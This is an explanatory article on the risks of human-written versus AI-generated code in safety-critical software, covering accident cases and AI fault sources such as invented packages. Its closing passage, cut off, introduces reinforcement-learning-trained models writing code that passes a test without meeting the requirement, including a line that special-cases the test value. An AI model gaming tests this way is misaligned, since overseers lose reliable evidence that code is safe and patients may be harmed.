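# Human-written and AI-generated code in safety-critical systems: the risks of each and the place of human review

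## What makes software safety-critical, and who or what writes it?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, car brakes, pacemakers and the shutdown systems of chemical plants, most of which now depend on software. For decades people wrote that software by hand or produced it with tools that followed fixed rules. Programmers can now also use a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and code, to write some of it. Manufacturers therefore have to decide how far to trust such code, and whether an engineer must still read it before it goes into a machine.

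### Faults, failures and hazards

A fault is a mistake in the code or in its specification, the written statement of what the code should do. It can remain for years without any effect. A failure happens when the running system meets conditions that expose the fault and stops doing what it should. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an infusion pump delivering too much of a drug. The danger depends on the system the code runs in, so the same code can be harmless in a game and lethal in a pump. Whether a hazard leads to harm also depends partly on things outside the software, such as whether a nurse notices the problem or a mechanical valve limits the flow.

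Safety concerns harm from unintended malfunction, while security concerns harm from attack. The two can overlap, because a vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. Suppose a pump accepts settings over the hospital network, and its programmer set aside 16 bytes of memory for the drug's name but forgot to check the length of incoming names. The hospital's own software never sends a longer name, so the pump passes its tests and works for years. Then an attacker sends one. The extra bytes spill into the neighbouring memory, where the pump keeps its infusion rate, and the rate jumps from 5 millilitres an hour to 500. The patient is in the same danger as if the programmer had got the dose calculation wrong. An ordinary update that added a drug with a long name could have the same effect without an attacker. Other vulnerabilities, such as a flaw that leaks the pump's maintenance log,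 are probably only security problems.

### Why a spare computer does not help

Hardware breaks at random, and engineers guard against this by fitting spares. If two flight computers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking during a flight, and they break independently, the chance of losing both is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

Software faults are systematic rather than caused by wear. Every copy contains them from the day of release, and identical copies respond to the same input in the same way. Suppose an aircraft's two flight computers run the same program, and 1 flight in 10,000 produces an input that triggers a fault in it. Both computers receive that input and fail. The chance of losing both is still 1 in 10,000, so the spare gives no protection against this kind of failure.

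One remedy is to have two teams write separate programs for the same job. This helps only to the extent that the teams make different mistakes. If both programs contain the same fault, called a common-mode fault, comparing them will not reveal it. Similarly, when one language model writes both a piece of code and its tests, the same mistake may appear in both.

Engineers cannot estimate the failure rate of a new program the way they can for a relay, so safety standards grade software by the harm its failure could do. These grades are generally called integrity levels, and higher levels require more evidence of careful development.

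| Field | Standard | Grades, least to most severe | What sets the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | DO-178C | E, D, C, B, A | Effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it, from none (E) to catastrophic (A) |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | QM, then ASIL A, B, C, D | Severity of injury, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how well the driver can keep control |
| Industrial plant | IEC 61508 | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How much the safety function has to reduce the risk |
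| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | Class A, B, C | Injury still possible after outside safeguards: no unacceptable risk (A), non-serious injury (B), serious injury or death (C) |

SIL stands for safety integrity level, and ASIL is the automotive version. QM means that ordinary quality management is enough. Aircraft levels and medical device classes are lettered in opposite orders, so level A is the most dangerous grade in an aircraft and class A is the least dangerous in a medical device.

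*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of graded code, a short function that checks whether engine speed is between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute and reports an error if it isn't. A comment above the function lists its grade, ASIL D, and the numbers of the requirements it must meet, so that a reviewer can trace the code back to its purpose. The code is trivial, but its grade depends on what could happen if it were wrong. A single car contains software of many grades, from the music player to the brakes, so saying that AI "writes code for cars" means little without the grade.

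### Three kinds of author

A human programmer reads the requirement, asks colleagues what it means, and writes the code. Much of what the programmer knows never appears in the code. Engineers at AUMOVIO, the automotive company whose code Zinovyeva and colleagues studied, often leave out a check that a memory address is valid because they know another part of the program has already made it. Leaving out the check saves space and time on a small processor, but it depends on the other part staying as it is.

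A deterministic code generator uses fixed rules to translate a diagram into code. An engineer draws the control logic as connected blocks in a tool such as Simulink, and the generator translates each block. Rule-based generation of automotive code dates back to the late 1980s and 1990s, according to Zinovyeva and colleagues. The same diagram and settings always produce the same code, so what engineers learn by studying the generator also applies to later projects. The engineer can still make mistakes in the diagram, and the translation rules can also contain errors. A wrong rule produces faulty code for every block it applies to.

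A large language model has no such rules linking the requirement to the code. It produces code in small fragments, each a likely continuation of the text before it. The choice of fragment usually involves some chance, so the same request can yield two different programs. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior experts at four companies that make embedded software, meaning software built into a device. Participants raised this point repeatedly. One said the company could archive a ten-year-old compiler but not the language model, which matters for products that need support for a decade or longer. Another pointed out that the vendor can change the model, or the terms of access to it, at any time.

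The model's lack of repeatability affects how the code is written, not how it runs. Once compiled and stored, the code runs exactly as predictably as the same code written by a human. Human programmers are not repeatable either, and an engineer asked to write the same function twice, a year apart, would probably write two different functions. But the model lacks the advantage of a deterministic generator, which engineers can verify once and then rely on to translate correctly. The evidence has to come from checking each piece of code, as it does with a human author.

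The model and the human work from different information. Automotive code follows layered designs and in-house conventions that are rare in public code, and Zinovyeva and colleagues cite this scarcity as one reason general-purpose models fit the work poorly. Engineers can include some of the missing material in the request, but someone has to know that it is missing.

Real projects can also combine these ways of writing code. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) reviews published methods and identifies two routes from requirement to code. The language model either turns a text description directly into code or first produces an intermediate design, in one case a Simulink model, which engineers can check before any code exists.

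Writing a machine's code is also different from controlling the machine. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026) considers generative AI that would itself choose a patient's treatment or steer a car from spoken instructions, and warns that it would have almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software depends on. AI-generated code is ordinary code by the time it runs, so engineers can read it, test it and freeze it.

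### From a completed line to a coding agent

AI is least involved when it only completes code. The programmer types half a line, the model suggests the rest, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. Programmers can also request a whole function, which gives the AI a larger role. The assistant that Zinovyeva and colleagues built for AUMOVIO writes the body of a function from its name, inputs, documentation, the full text of its requirements and, where one exists, a diagram of the intended behaviour. The developer can then run a separate checking tool on the result, or on any other code.

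A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat until a task is done. If the compiler rejects its code, the agent reads the error message and tries again. One engineer told Sun and Staron that access to the compiler alone makes a model "much better". A person using code completion sees each line as it appears, but a person using an agent may first see a finished change spread over several files, without having followed the decisions that led to it.

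*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) uses a six-level scale to describe how companies adopt AI coding tools. At level 0, individuals use the tools without their employer's involvement. At level 1, the company provides an assistant, and at level 2, it uses an agent for one bounded task. At level 3, people direct several agents that pass work among themselves. At level 4, agents would build complete software from a general statement of intent, and at level 5, they would monitor and repair it on their own. Based on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, the paper places seven companies at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. None used anything higher in production.

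Even a company at level 2 can have no AI-generated code in its product. The bounded tasks in those four companies included writing documentation, analysing proposed changes, reviewing code and searching logs for faults.

### How much AI-generated code is in use?

The high figures for AI use come from vendors. Black Duck (2025), which sells software security products, commissioned a survey of 785 development and security professionals in the embedded field in June 2025, and reported that 89.3% of organisations used AI coding assistants. A quarter of the organisations prohibited the assistants, but Black Duck reports that three quarters of those, nearly a fifth of the whole sample, admitted that their developers used them anyway.

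RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software, found in its own survey that 80.5% of respondents used AI tools in embedded development and 83.5% had deployed AI-generated code to production systems. The second figure may be higher because some respondents counted code from suppliers or understood the questions differently. According to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*, the deployment figure includes use "in limited cases", and respondents named testing (28%) as a use of AI more often than code generation (19%). Another vendor, Perforce (2026), surveyed about 450 automotive professionals and reported that 71% used AI in product design, which covers much more than writing code.

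One reason for caution is that these companies sell remedies for the problems their surveys describe. A bigger reason is that the headline figures count people or organisations that use AI somewhere, so a firm where one engineer had a model write a test script counts the same as a firm where an agent rewrote the brake controller. Embedded software is also not always safety-critical, since products such as doorbells contain it.

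Academic studies are small, but they come closer to what engineers do, and they show more reluctance to use AI. One company in the interviews by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues used AI to search its scattered product documentation but avoided it for embedded code because the results were hard to review and debug. Two participants said that for complex or unusual tasks, writing the code themselves was quicker than going through the model's version line by line. An engineer at a machinery company similarly told Sun and Staron that a developer cannot simply take the generated code and has to rewrite it.

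*Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (Kjellberg, Basu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an April 2026 workshop with 40 staff of an embedded-systems company of about 20,000 employees. Participants expected agents to take over much of the implementation within three to five years, and engineers to move towards checking the results. When asked how they wanted AI in their teams, 70% chose having developers use agents over having agents replace developers. These expectations and preferences do not measure present use.

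The AUMOVIO pilot is the closest thing to direct evidence. For two weeks, nine developers used the assistant on their own tasks in active automotive projects; four used it daily and four rarely. Zinovyeva and colleagues, most of whom work for Amazon Web Services, relied on the developers' own reports and did not record whether any generated code entered the product. In a separate questionnaire by Petrovic and colleagues, all nine respondents, seven of them from industry, used generative AI for software development, most of them for code, but nine people are too few to represent an industry.

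AI tools now seem to be common in companies that make embedded software, but none of these sources reports how much AI-generated code runs at ASIL D in cars or at level A in aircraft. The figures AI laboratories give for their own code are not a substitute, because those companies write a different kind of software under different rules.

Which code is more dangerous depends on what faults each author introduces, which of those faults the checks catch before release, and what each author can do with its access, whether by mistake or in breach of the rules. Adoption figures would not settle this. The three factors have to be considered together, because an author who makes many mistakes that the compiler rejects may be safer than one who makes a single mistake that passes every test and reaches a patient.

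## How do human programmers introduce dangerous faults?

Human programmers introduce faults when they make mistakes in carrying out a sound plan, or when they correctly carry out a plan that is wrong. Faults in the plan are harder to catch because the code does what its author intended. A compiler may reject a typing error within seconds, but a wrong assumption about how a rocket flies can go undetected through years of testing.

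### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason developed one of the most widely used classifications of human error. A slip is a failure of attention while carrying out a plan, and a lapse is a failure of memory. A mistake is a plan that was wrong from the start. *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) gives a programming example of each: a typing error, a wrongly remembered name for an operation, and a badly designed algorithm. All three can also produce code that compiles and runs, as in these lines from an imaginary infusion pump:

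```c
if (rate > 500) stop_pump();            /* slip */
set_rate(2);                            /* lapse */
pressure = (sensor_a + sensor_b) / 2;   /* mistake */
```

In the first line, the programmer meant to type 50. In the second, the programmer wanted 2 millilitres a minute but forgot that `set_rate` works in millilitres an hour, so the patient gets 2 millilitres an hour instead of 120. In the third, the programmer averaged two pressure sensors to get a steadier reading. If one sensor fails and reads zero, the average is half the true pressure, and the pump may not notice a blocked tube.

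A reviewer has a good chance of spotting the slip if the requirement gives a maximum of 50. But the averaging line looks fine, and a test of whether the average is correct will pass. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) similarly argues that planning errors in spreadsheets probably leave few traces for an automated tool to find.

Mistakes can come from applying a familiar rule or from reasoning without one. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) traces this distinction to studies of experienced professionals. For example, averaging works well for sensors with random noise but badly when a sensor has stopped working. Experience can therefore make a mistake more likely when a new situation resembles an old one but differs in an important way.

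Working conditions affect these errors differently. Slips and lapses occur in routine tasks that need little conscious attention. *Degradation and Failure Mechanisms of Complex Systems* (2021) notes that even a very short distraction can cause them. Lapses often happen when people have too much to remember at once. Fatigue probably makes both slips and lapses more common. Deadlines leave less time for checking, and an unclear requirement forces the programmer to guess. When experienced staff leave, their successors may not know why a piece of code has to stay as it is. The evidence is much better for unclear requirements than for fatigue or turnover, partly because accident investigators seldom establish why a programmer made a particular error.

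### Therac-25: a timing fault without a hardware safeguard

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Hospitals in the United States and Canada had only 11 of the machines, according to Feitelson's lecture slides on that paper.

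The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, it sent a weak beam directly into the patient, using magnets to spread it. For X-rays, it fired a much stronger beam at a metal target, which converted the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient received a huge dose.

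One part of the program read what the operator typed while another set up the machine. An operator who selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds could change the screen without changing all of the machine's settings. The beam could then fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron position. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. An operator or tester who typed slowly would never trigger it.

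An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries. These are circuits or mechanical devices that block the beam when the equipment is in an unsafe position. The designers of the Therac-25 left out much of this protection and relied on software instead. The Therac-20's good safety record was partly due to its interlocks, so it was weak evidence that the software could be trusted without them.

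The response to the first accidents was also inadequate. The manufacturer modified the Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985 after an overdose in Hamilton. That December, a patient in Yakima developed striped reddening of the skin, but her treatment continued. Leveson and Turner found that nobody acknowledged a malfunction there until after later accidents had been explained. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that much about how the company developed and tested the software remains unknown because there was never an official investigation. Thirty years after the accidents, she warned in *The Therac-25* that when engineers still include hardware backups, software often controls those too.

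### Ariane 5: an old assumption in a new rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Both ran the same software, taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the units before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had designed it that way for earlier Ariane rockets so that they could quickly restart a countdown that stopped in its final seconds. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature.

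The alignment code converted a value related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit number with a decimal point to a signed 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut itself down after any such error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond cycle. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that the airflow tore it apart.

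Engineers left out the protection deliberately. They had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but protected only four because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80% and believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about horizontal speed. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the values against Ariane 5's planned trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The code contained no explanation for the missing protection, so an engineer reading it later would not have seen the assumption behind it.

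Testing could have revealed the problem. The supplier tested the unit thoroughly for environmental conditions, but nobody tested it with signals representing an Ariane 5 launch. Engineers had planned to include the real units in the full flight simulations, but in 1992 they changed the plan and used software imitations instead. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought the technical reasons for this were valid but criticised the assumption that earlier use on Ariane 4 had proved the unit safe.

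Human review also missed the fault. The board called reviews the main means of preventing failures and credited them with resolving thousands of problems in the programme. But it named the review process as a contributory factor, because reviewers had not fully analysed the software's limits or noticed that the tests could not expose those limits. To find the fault, reviewers would probably have needed the new rocket's trajectory as well as the code.

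The shutdown rule reflected a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. On this flight, it switched off two units whose hardware was working, because both ran the same faulty program.

### The 737 MAX: code that met a dangerous requirement

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the dangerous decision was in the requirements. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up, so that it would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down based on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. That sensor failed in both of the crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down (Fortune, 2020).

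The code appears to have done what Boeing designed it to do. A reviewer who compared it line by line with its requirements could have approved it. In a better review, someone would have asked why the function relied on one sensor, why it could keep activating, and how pilots would respond when most of them did not know it existed.

The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny during certification, according to passages from its *Final Committee Report* quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*.

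Boeing had evidence against its assumption about pilots. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the condition catastrophic. The federal guidelines are based on a response within four seconds, according to Courthouse News. CBS News reports that six internal documents included the test result over several years, but Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its customers, and the rules did not require it to. In 2016, one engineer asked about repeated MCAS activation, and another employee questioned the use of a single sensor.

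The committee also blamed production pressures, Business Jet Traveler reports, which gives some support to the idea that deadlines make dangerous faults more likely. After the crashes, the FAA required MCAS to use two sensors, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

### CrowdStrike: 21 inputs expected, 20 supplied

A more recent failure came from a mismatch between two parts of CrowdStrike's security software. The software runs in the core of the Windows operating system, so if it crashes, it can stop the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company released an update that caused a widespread outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault had gone unnoticed since February.

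That month, CrowdStrike released a version of the program with a new type of detection rule. The file defining the rule type listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. For months this had no effect, because every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. The July update contained a rule that required a specific value for that input. The program tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, reached memory outside the list, and crashed.

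Several checks had missed the mismatch. The 12 automated test cases all accepted any value for the 21st input. A separate validation program checked the update against the definition file, which listed 21 inputs, and approved it. No tool compared the definition with the code when CrowdStrike built the program. CrowdStrike wrote one on the day of the outage, which suggests that the check was easy to add once someone knew it was needed. The program also did not check the length of the list before reading from it. After the outage, the company began releasing such updates in stages so that a faulty one would reach fewer computers. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

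CrowdStrike attributes the detection rules to its engineers but does not say who wrote the code that supplied 20 inputs. A person probably wrote it, but this is undocumented, so the case is better evidence about weak checks than about human programmers. The software was also not a dedicated safety system, but the same error could occur in one, for example if a pump's display tried to read more values than its controller provided.

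### How many dangerous faults begin before the code?

Individual accidents cannot show which causes are most common. Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied software errors that engineers found while assembling and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Her 1993 study covered 87 errors in Voyager and 122 in Galileo that she classed as safety-related because their effects could be significant or catastrophic (Colyer, 2017, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*).

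In about half the cases (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the required function was present but behaved incorrectly. The other errors included missing operations, incorrect interactions with other components, and wrong values in conditions or limits. Wrong values were especially dangerous, with a 73% chance of being safety-related. The mistyped pump limit above is an error of this kind.

Lutz then looked for the human error behind each fault and found that incorrect behaviour, missing operations and wrong limits came mainly from misunderstood requirements. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related faults of these three kinds. Faults at interfaces came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and the engineers responsible for the whole system. Errors without safety consequences more often began in the design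 phase.

These figures describe faults that survived until late testing. Programmers, compilers and earlier tests had presumably already removed many simple slips, so requirements probably account for a smaller share of all the errors people make. But the faults that survive are the ones most likely to hurt someone. Lutz recommended, among other things, identifying hazards early, encouraging informal communication between teams, and requiring software to handle unexpected inputs safely.

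Later work reached similar conclusions. In a review described by NASA (2013), engineers traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, rather than to coding errors. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) argues that engineers continue to discover requirements after a complex system enters service. Programmers may therefore start work without a complete specification.

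The broadest collection is Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, which classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. Prokop, a software specialist at NASA, judged that additional code could have prevented 40% of the incidents, including cases where nobody had anticipated a situation or written a requirement for it. Only ten incidents, or 18%, were traditional programming errors, and no incident came from a compiler, programming language or operating system. The software produced wrong output in 85% of cases and stopped or lagged in the rest, so a backup that takes over only when the main computer stops responding would miss most of these failures.

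The exact shares depend heavily on judgement, and moving a few cases between categories would change them noticeably. Prokop counts Ariane 5 as a programming error, but the inquiry board blamed specification and design errors. She also lists the 737 MAX among the incidents that engineers could not reasonably have foreseen, even though Boeing employees had raised relevant questions during development. Still, the evidence from spacecraft is fairly consistent that many dangerous faults begin before anyone writes code. The evidence is weaker for cars and medical devices, which have different development processes and much larger production runs.

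### Why fault density is a poor measure of danger

Fault density is the number of known faults per thousand lines of code. Comparing authors by fault density gives different results depending on which faults are counted. Some counts include every fault found during development, while others include only those found after release. Careful testing raises the first count, which can make a careful team look worse, and lowers the second.

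Fault density also depends on which code is counted. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes 1.4 million lines of code that supported the development and testing of the Space Shuttle's flight software. Suppose engineers found 50 faults in 500,000 lines of flight code, a density of 0.1 per thousand lines. Adding the support code to the total without counting its faults would lower the density to about 0.03, although the flight software would be no safer.

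Lutz's counts are not enough to calculate a fault density, which would also require the size of the programs and a full count of their faults. The accident investigations do not provide a reliable baseline either. Even an accurate density would not measure how dangerous the faults are, because it would count a misspelt message and Ariane 5's unprotected conversion as one fault each.

### What human authors contribute to safety

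Human programmers can draw on knowledge of the physical system that never appears in the specification. In 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop doubts that a written requirement would have been the best way to prevent this and suggests that realistic testing might have worked better. An engineer who thought through a flight across the Pacific might also have seen the problem. But programmers can go wrong by relying on such knowledge after conditions change, as the Ariane engineers did when they relied on physical limits that did not hold for the new rocket.

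People can also question a requirement instead of implementing it. Boeing employees asked the right questions about MCAS before the aircraft entered service, but this did not prevent the crashes because the company did not change the design. A programmer's judgement therefore protects the public only if someone with the authority to stop a project acts on it.

Personal accountability gives engineers another reason to be careful. If a brake controller fails, the engineer who approved it can lose a job or a professional reputation and may have to explain the approval to investigators. A language model has no career at stake. It is hard to say how much accountability reduces faults, and accountability weakens when many people share a decision. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to leave the Ariane variables unprotected, so no single engineer was responsible for the risk. Fear of blame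 can also encourage people to hide problems, and the House committee found a "culture of concealment" at Boeing.

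## How do AI models introduce faults, and what do they learn from training data?

Human programmers introduce faults through lapses of attention and memory, or because of gaps in their knowledge of the machine. A language model's faults come from the code in its training data, the results rewarded in training, and details missing from the request. Some of the model's faults are one-off errors, but others reflect a training bias, a systematic tendency that can recur wherever people use the same model.

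### How a model produces code

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large collection of text and code. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, a fragment a few characters long, and a training program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct token more likely. Pretraining by itself does not favour good code over bad code that is equally common. Developers then train the model on examples of helpful answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For coding tasks, the score often comes from running tests.

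When a programmer sends a request, the coding tool adds other material to it, such as the open file. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. This repeats until the code is complete. Suppose the task is to copy a drug's name into 16 bytes of an infusion pump's memory. The model might give a 60% chance to code using `strcpy`, a C function that copies text of any length, and 30% to code using `snprintf`, which stops at a set limit. Unless something else checks the length, about six programs in ten would let a long name overwrite neighbouring memory.

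A coding agent can remove many chance errors by compiling the code and running tests. These checks help less with a bad pattern learned from training data or a missing requirement, because code with either problem can compile and pass every test the agent has.

### Common patterns in public code

Most training code comes from public repositories. The first version of The Stack, one collection of this code, held 6 terabytes in 358 programming languages, according to *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Public repositories contain known vulnerabilities, and most don't enforce secure coding. The report cites research showing that vulnerabilities in training data can reappear in a model's output. But model developers disclose little about their data, so outsiders can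 rarely trace a particular fault to its source.

A pattern can also be acceptable in the program it was written for and dangerous elsewhere. Much public code requests more memory from the operating system while it runs. If the request fails, a photo editor can show an error and close, but a flight controller has to keep working, so safety-critical projects often restrict this practice. Removing every known vulnerability from the training data would not remove a model's bias toward it, because the original code was fine for its purpose.

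Ji and colleagues cite a 2023 Meta study in which models with more advanced coding skills were more likely to produce insecure code, possibly because they reproduced common insecure patterns more faithfully. They also point out that popular coding benchmarks measured whether code worked but not whether it was secure. The models in the Meta study are now several generations old, so the finding may not hold for current models, but it is a reason to test security separately from coding ability.

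### Old interfaces and rare conventions

A model's training data ends on some date and contains old code alongside new code. If programmers used version 1 of an interface (the set of functions that one piece of software offers to another) for ten years and version 2 for six months, most of the examples will show version 1. Ji and colleagues list outdated libraries with unrepaired vulnerabilities among the external code that models may call.

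A function that keeps its name but changes its meaning is more dangerous than one that has been removed, because the compiler will reject a call to a function that no longer exists. For example, `set_rate` in a pump library might once have taken millilitres an hour but now take millilitres a minute. A model trained mostly on the old version could write `set_rate(120)` for a patient who needs 120 millilitres an hour. The code would compile, and the pump would run 60 times too fast. A programmer could make the same mistake from memory, but the model may repeat it for every customer who uses the library. Including the current documentation in the request would probably prevent most such errors.

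Ji and colleagues expect models to generally do better with common tasks and languages, because the training data is more likely to include similar examples, but they do not measure this. If so, models would do worse on embedded software, and Zinovyeva and colleagues made a similar argument about automotive code. Much of the public code for small processors probably comes from hobby and teaching projects, which seldom need to detect a failed sensor. A manufacturer's own rules, such as how old a sensor reading may be before the program must reject it, may not appear in any public code.

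### A sensor check with and without its requirement

A short request can lead a model to leave out safety checks even if it has learned good patterns. For example, an infusion pump might measure the pressure in the patient's tube in whole kilopascals and sound an alarm above 100, because high pressure means a blockage. The program has to check that each reading is valid before using it. The two versions below are illustrations, not the output of a particular model.

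A programmer might ask for "a function that checks whether a pressure reading is valid". A reasonable answer would be:

```c
bool reading_valid(const reading_t *r)
{
    return r->status == SENSOR_OK;
}
```

The full requirement asks for more. The function must reject a reading if the pointer to it is null (meaning that it points to no reading), if the sensor reports an error, if the pressure is below −10 or above 150 kilopascals, or if the reading is more than 200 milliseconds old. The answer then becomes:

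```c
bool reading_valid(const reading_t *r, uint32_t now_ms)
{
    if (r == NULL) return false;                     /* no reading */
    if (r->status != SENSOR_OK) return false;        /* sensor error */
    if (r->kpa < -10 || r->kpa > 150) return false;  /* impossible value */
    if (now_ms - r->time_ms > 200u) return false;    /* stale reading */
    return true;
}
```

The first version lacks three of the four checks:

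| Missing check | What goes wrong | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Null pointer | The program starts before the first reading arrives and reads unrelated memory | The pump crashes and stops the infusion, or acts on a meaningless value |
| Range | A broken wire produces a reading of −50 while the sensor still reports that it is working | The program treats the pressure as low and gives no alarm when the tube is blocked |
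| Stale timestamp | The sensor stops updating, and its last normal reading stays in memory | The program gives no alarm for any blockage that starts later |

In the last two cases, the patient may receive no drug while the display shows a normal infusion. The stale reading is the hardest to notice because both its status and its value look right. Any test that uses a fresh reading will miss the fault. The fault is also awkward to repair because the short function does not receive the current time, so adding the check means changing every piece of code that calls the function.

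A model may add a null check or a range check without being told to, but it cannot work out from the short request that the limits are 150 kilopascals and 200 milliseconds. An invented limit, such as 5 seconds instead of 200 milliseconds, can be harder to spot than a missing check because the code looks careful and a reviewer may assume that someone specified the number.

Human programmers can also write the short version, and misunderstood requirements caused many of the spacecraft faults that Lutz studied. But a programmer who knows the pump may ask how old a reading can be. A missing null check is not a fault if another part of the program has already made the check. The engineers at AUMOVIO knew that it had, and a model would need the same information.

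*Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) manually classified errors in code generated by earlier models and found that conflicts with the user's requirements were particularly common, and that the quality of the request affected the errors. Engineers can reduce these errors by supplying the full requirement, but only if it is written correctly.

### Invented packages and interfaces

Models sometimes refer to software that does not exist. Programmers build much of their software from packages, collections of ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails and the programmer notices. But an attacker can register the name first and upload malicious code, which then runs on the programmer's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

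Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented package names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment with the same questions and five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, close to the earlier rate for commercial models. The main improvement was in open models, although DeepSeek V3.2 was the only open model tested. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package.

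Other models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some very small ones, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Looking up relevant package information and adding it to the request reduced this to 11.5%. Manufacturers that want to keep their source code off outside servers may choose small models that run on their own computers, so the higher rate may matter more to them than the largest models' results.

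These rates depend partly on how researchers count. The 24.7% figure would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python as invented packages. Churilov's earlier versions gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they treated some correct import statements as errors. His corrected version is more reliable because it checks each name against the live registries, but he is its only author and apparently no one else has repeated the work.

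Attackers seem to have exploited few of these names so far. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (roughly 1%) within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but some of the others may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

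Checking that a package exists does not show that it is safe. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong package names produced by small local models already existed on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages, which would pass an existence check. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as the model generates them, but a real package can still be malicious.

A malicious package is more likely to affect the Python script that tests an infusion pump, or the computer that builds its software, than the code inside the pump, which probably won't download anything from PyPI. The package could falsify a test result or alter the finished program. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extends this research to Rust, a newer language that some embedded developers use and in which packages are also common.

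Invented interfaces are a more direct risk in embedded C code. If a model invents a function name, the compiler or the next build step will usually report an error, but they won't catch an invented number. Suppose a model writes code that sets bit 3 of a control register to turn on the watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor if the program hangs. If the chip uses bit 4, the code compiles but the watchdog stays off. Nobody will notice until the program hangs, unless a test makes it hang deliberately.

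### Code that passes the test but not the requirement

Reinforcement learning introduces a different problem, because a test measures only part of what a requirement asks for. Suppose a pump must stop when the pressure exceeds 100 kilopascals, and the only test supplies a reading of 120. All three of these lines pass:

```c
if (kpa == 120) stop_pump();
if (kpa > 110)  stop_pump();
if (kpa > 100)  stop_pump();
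```

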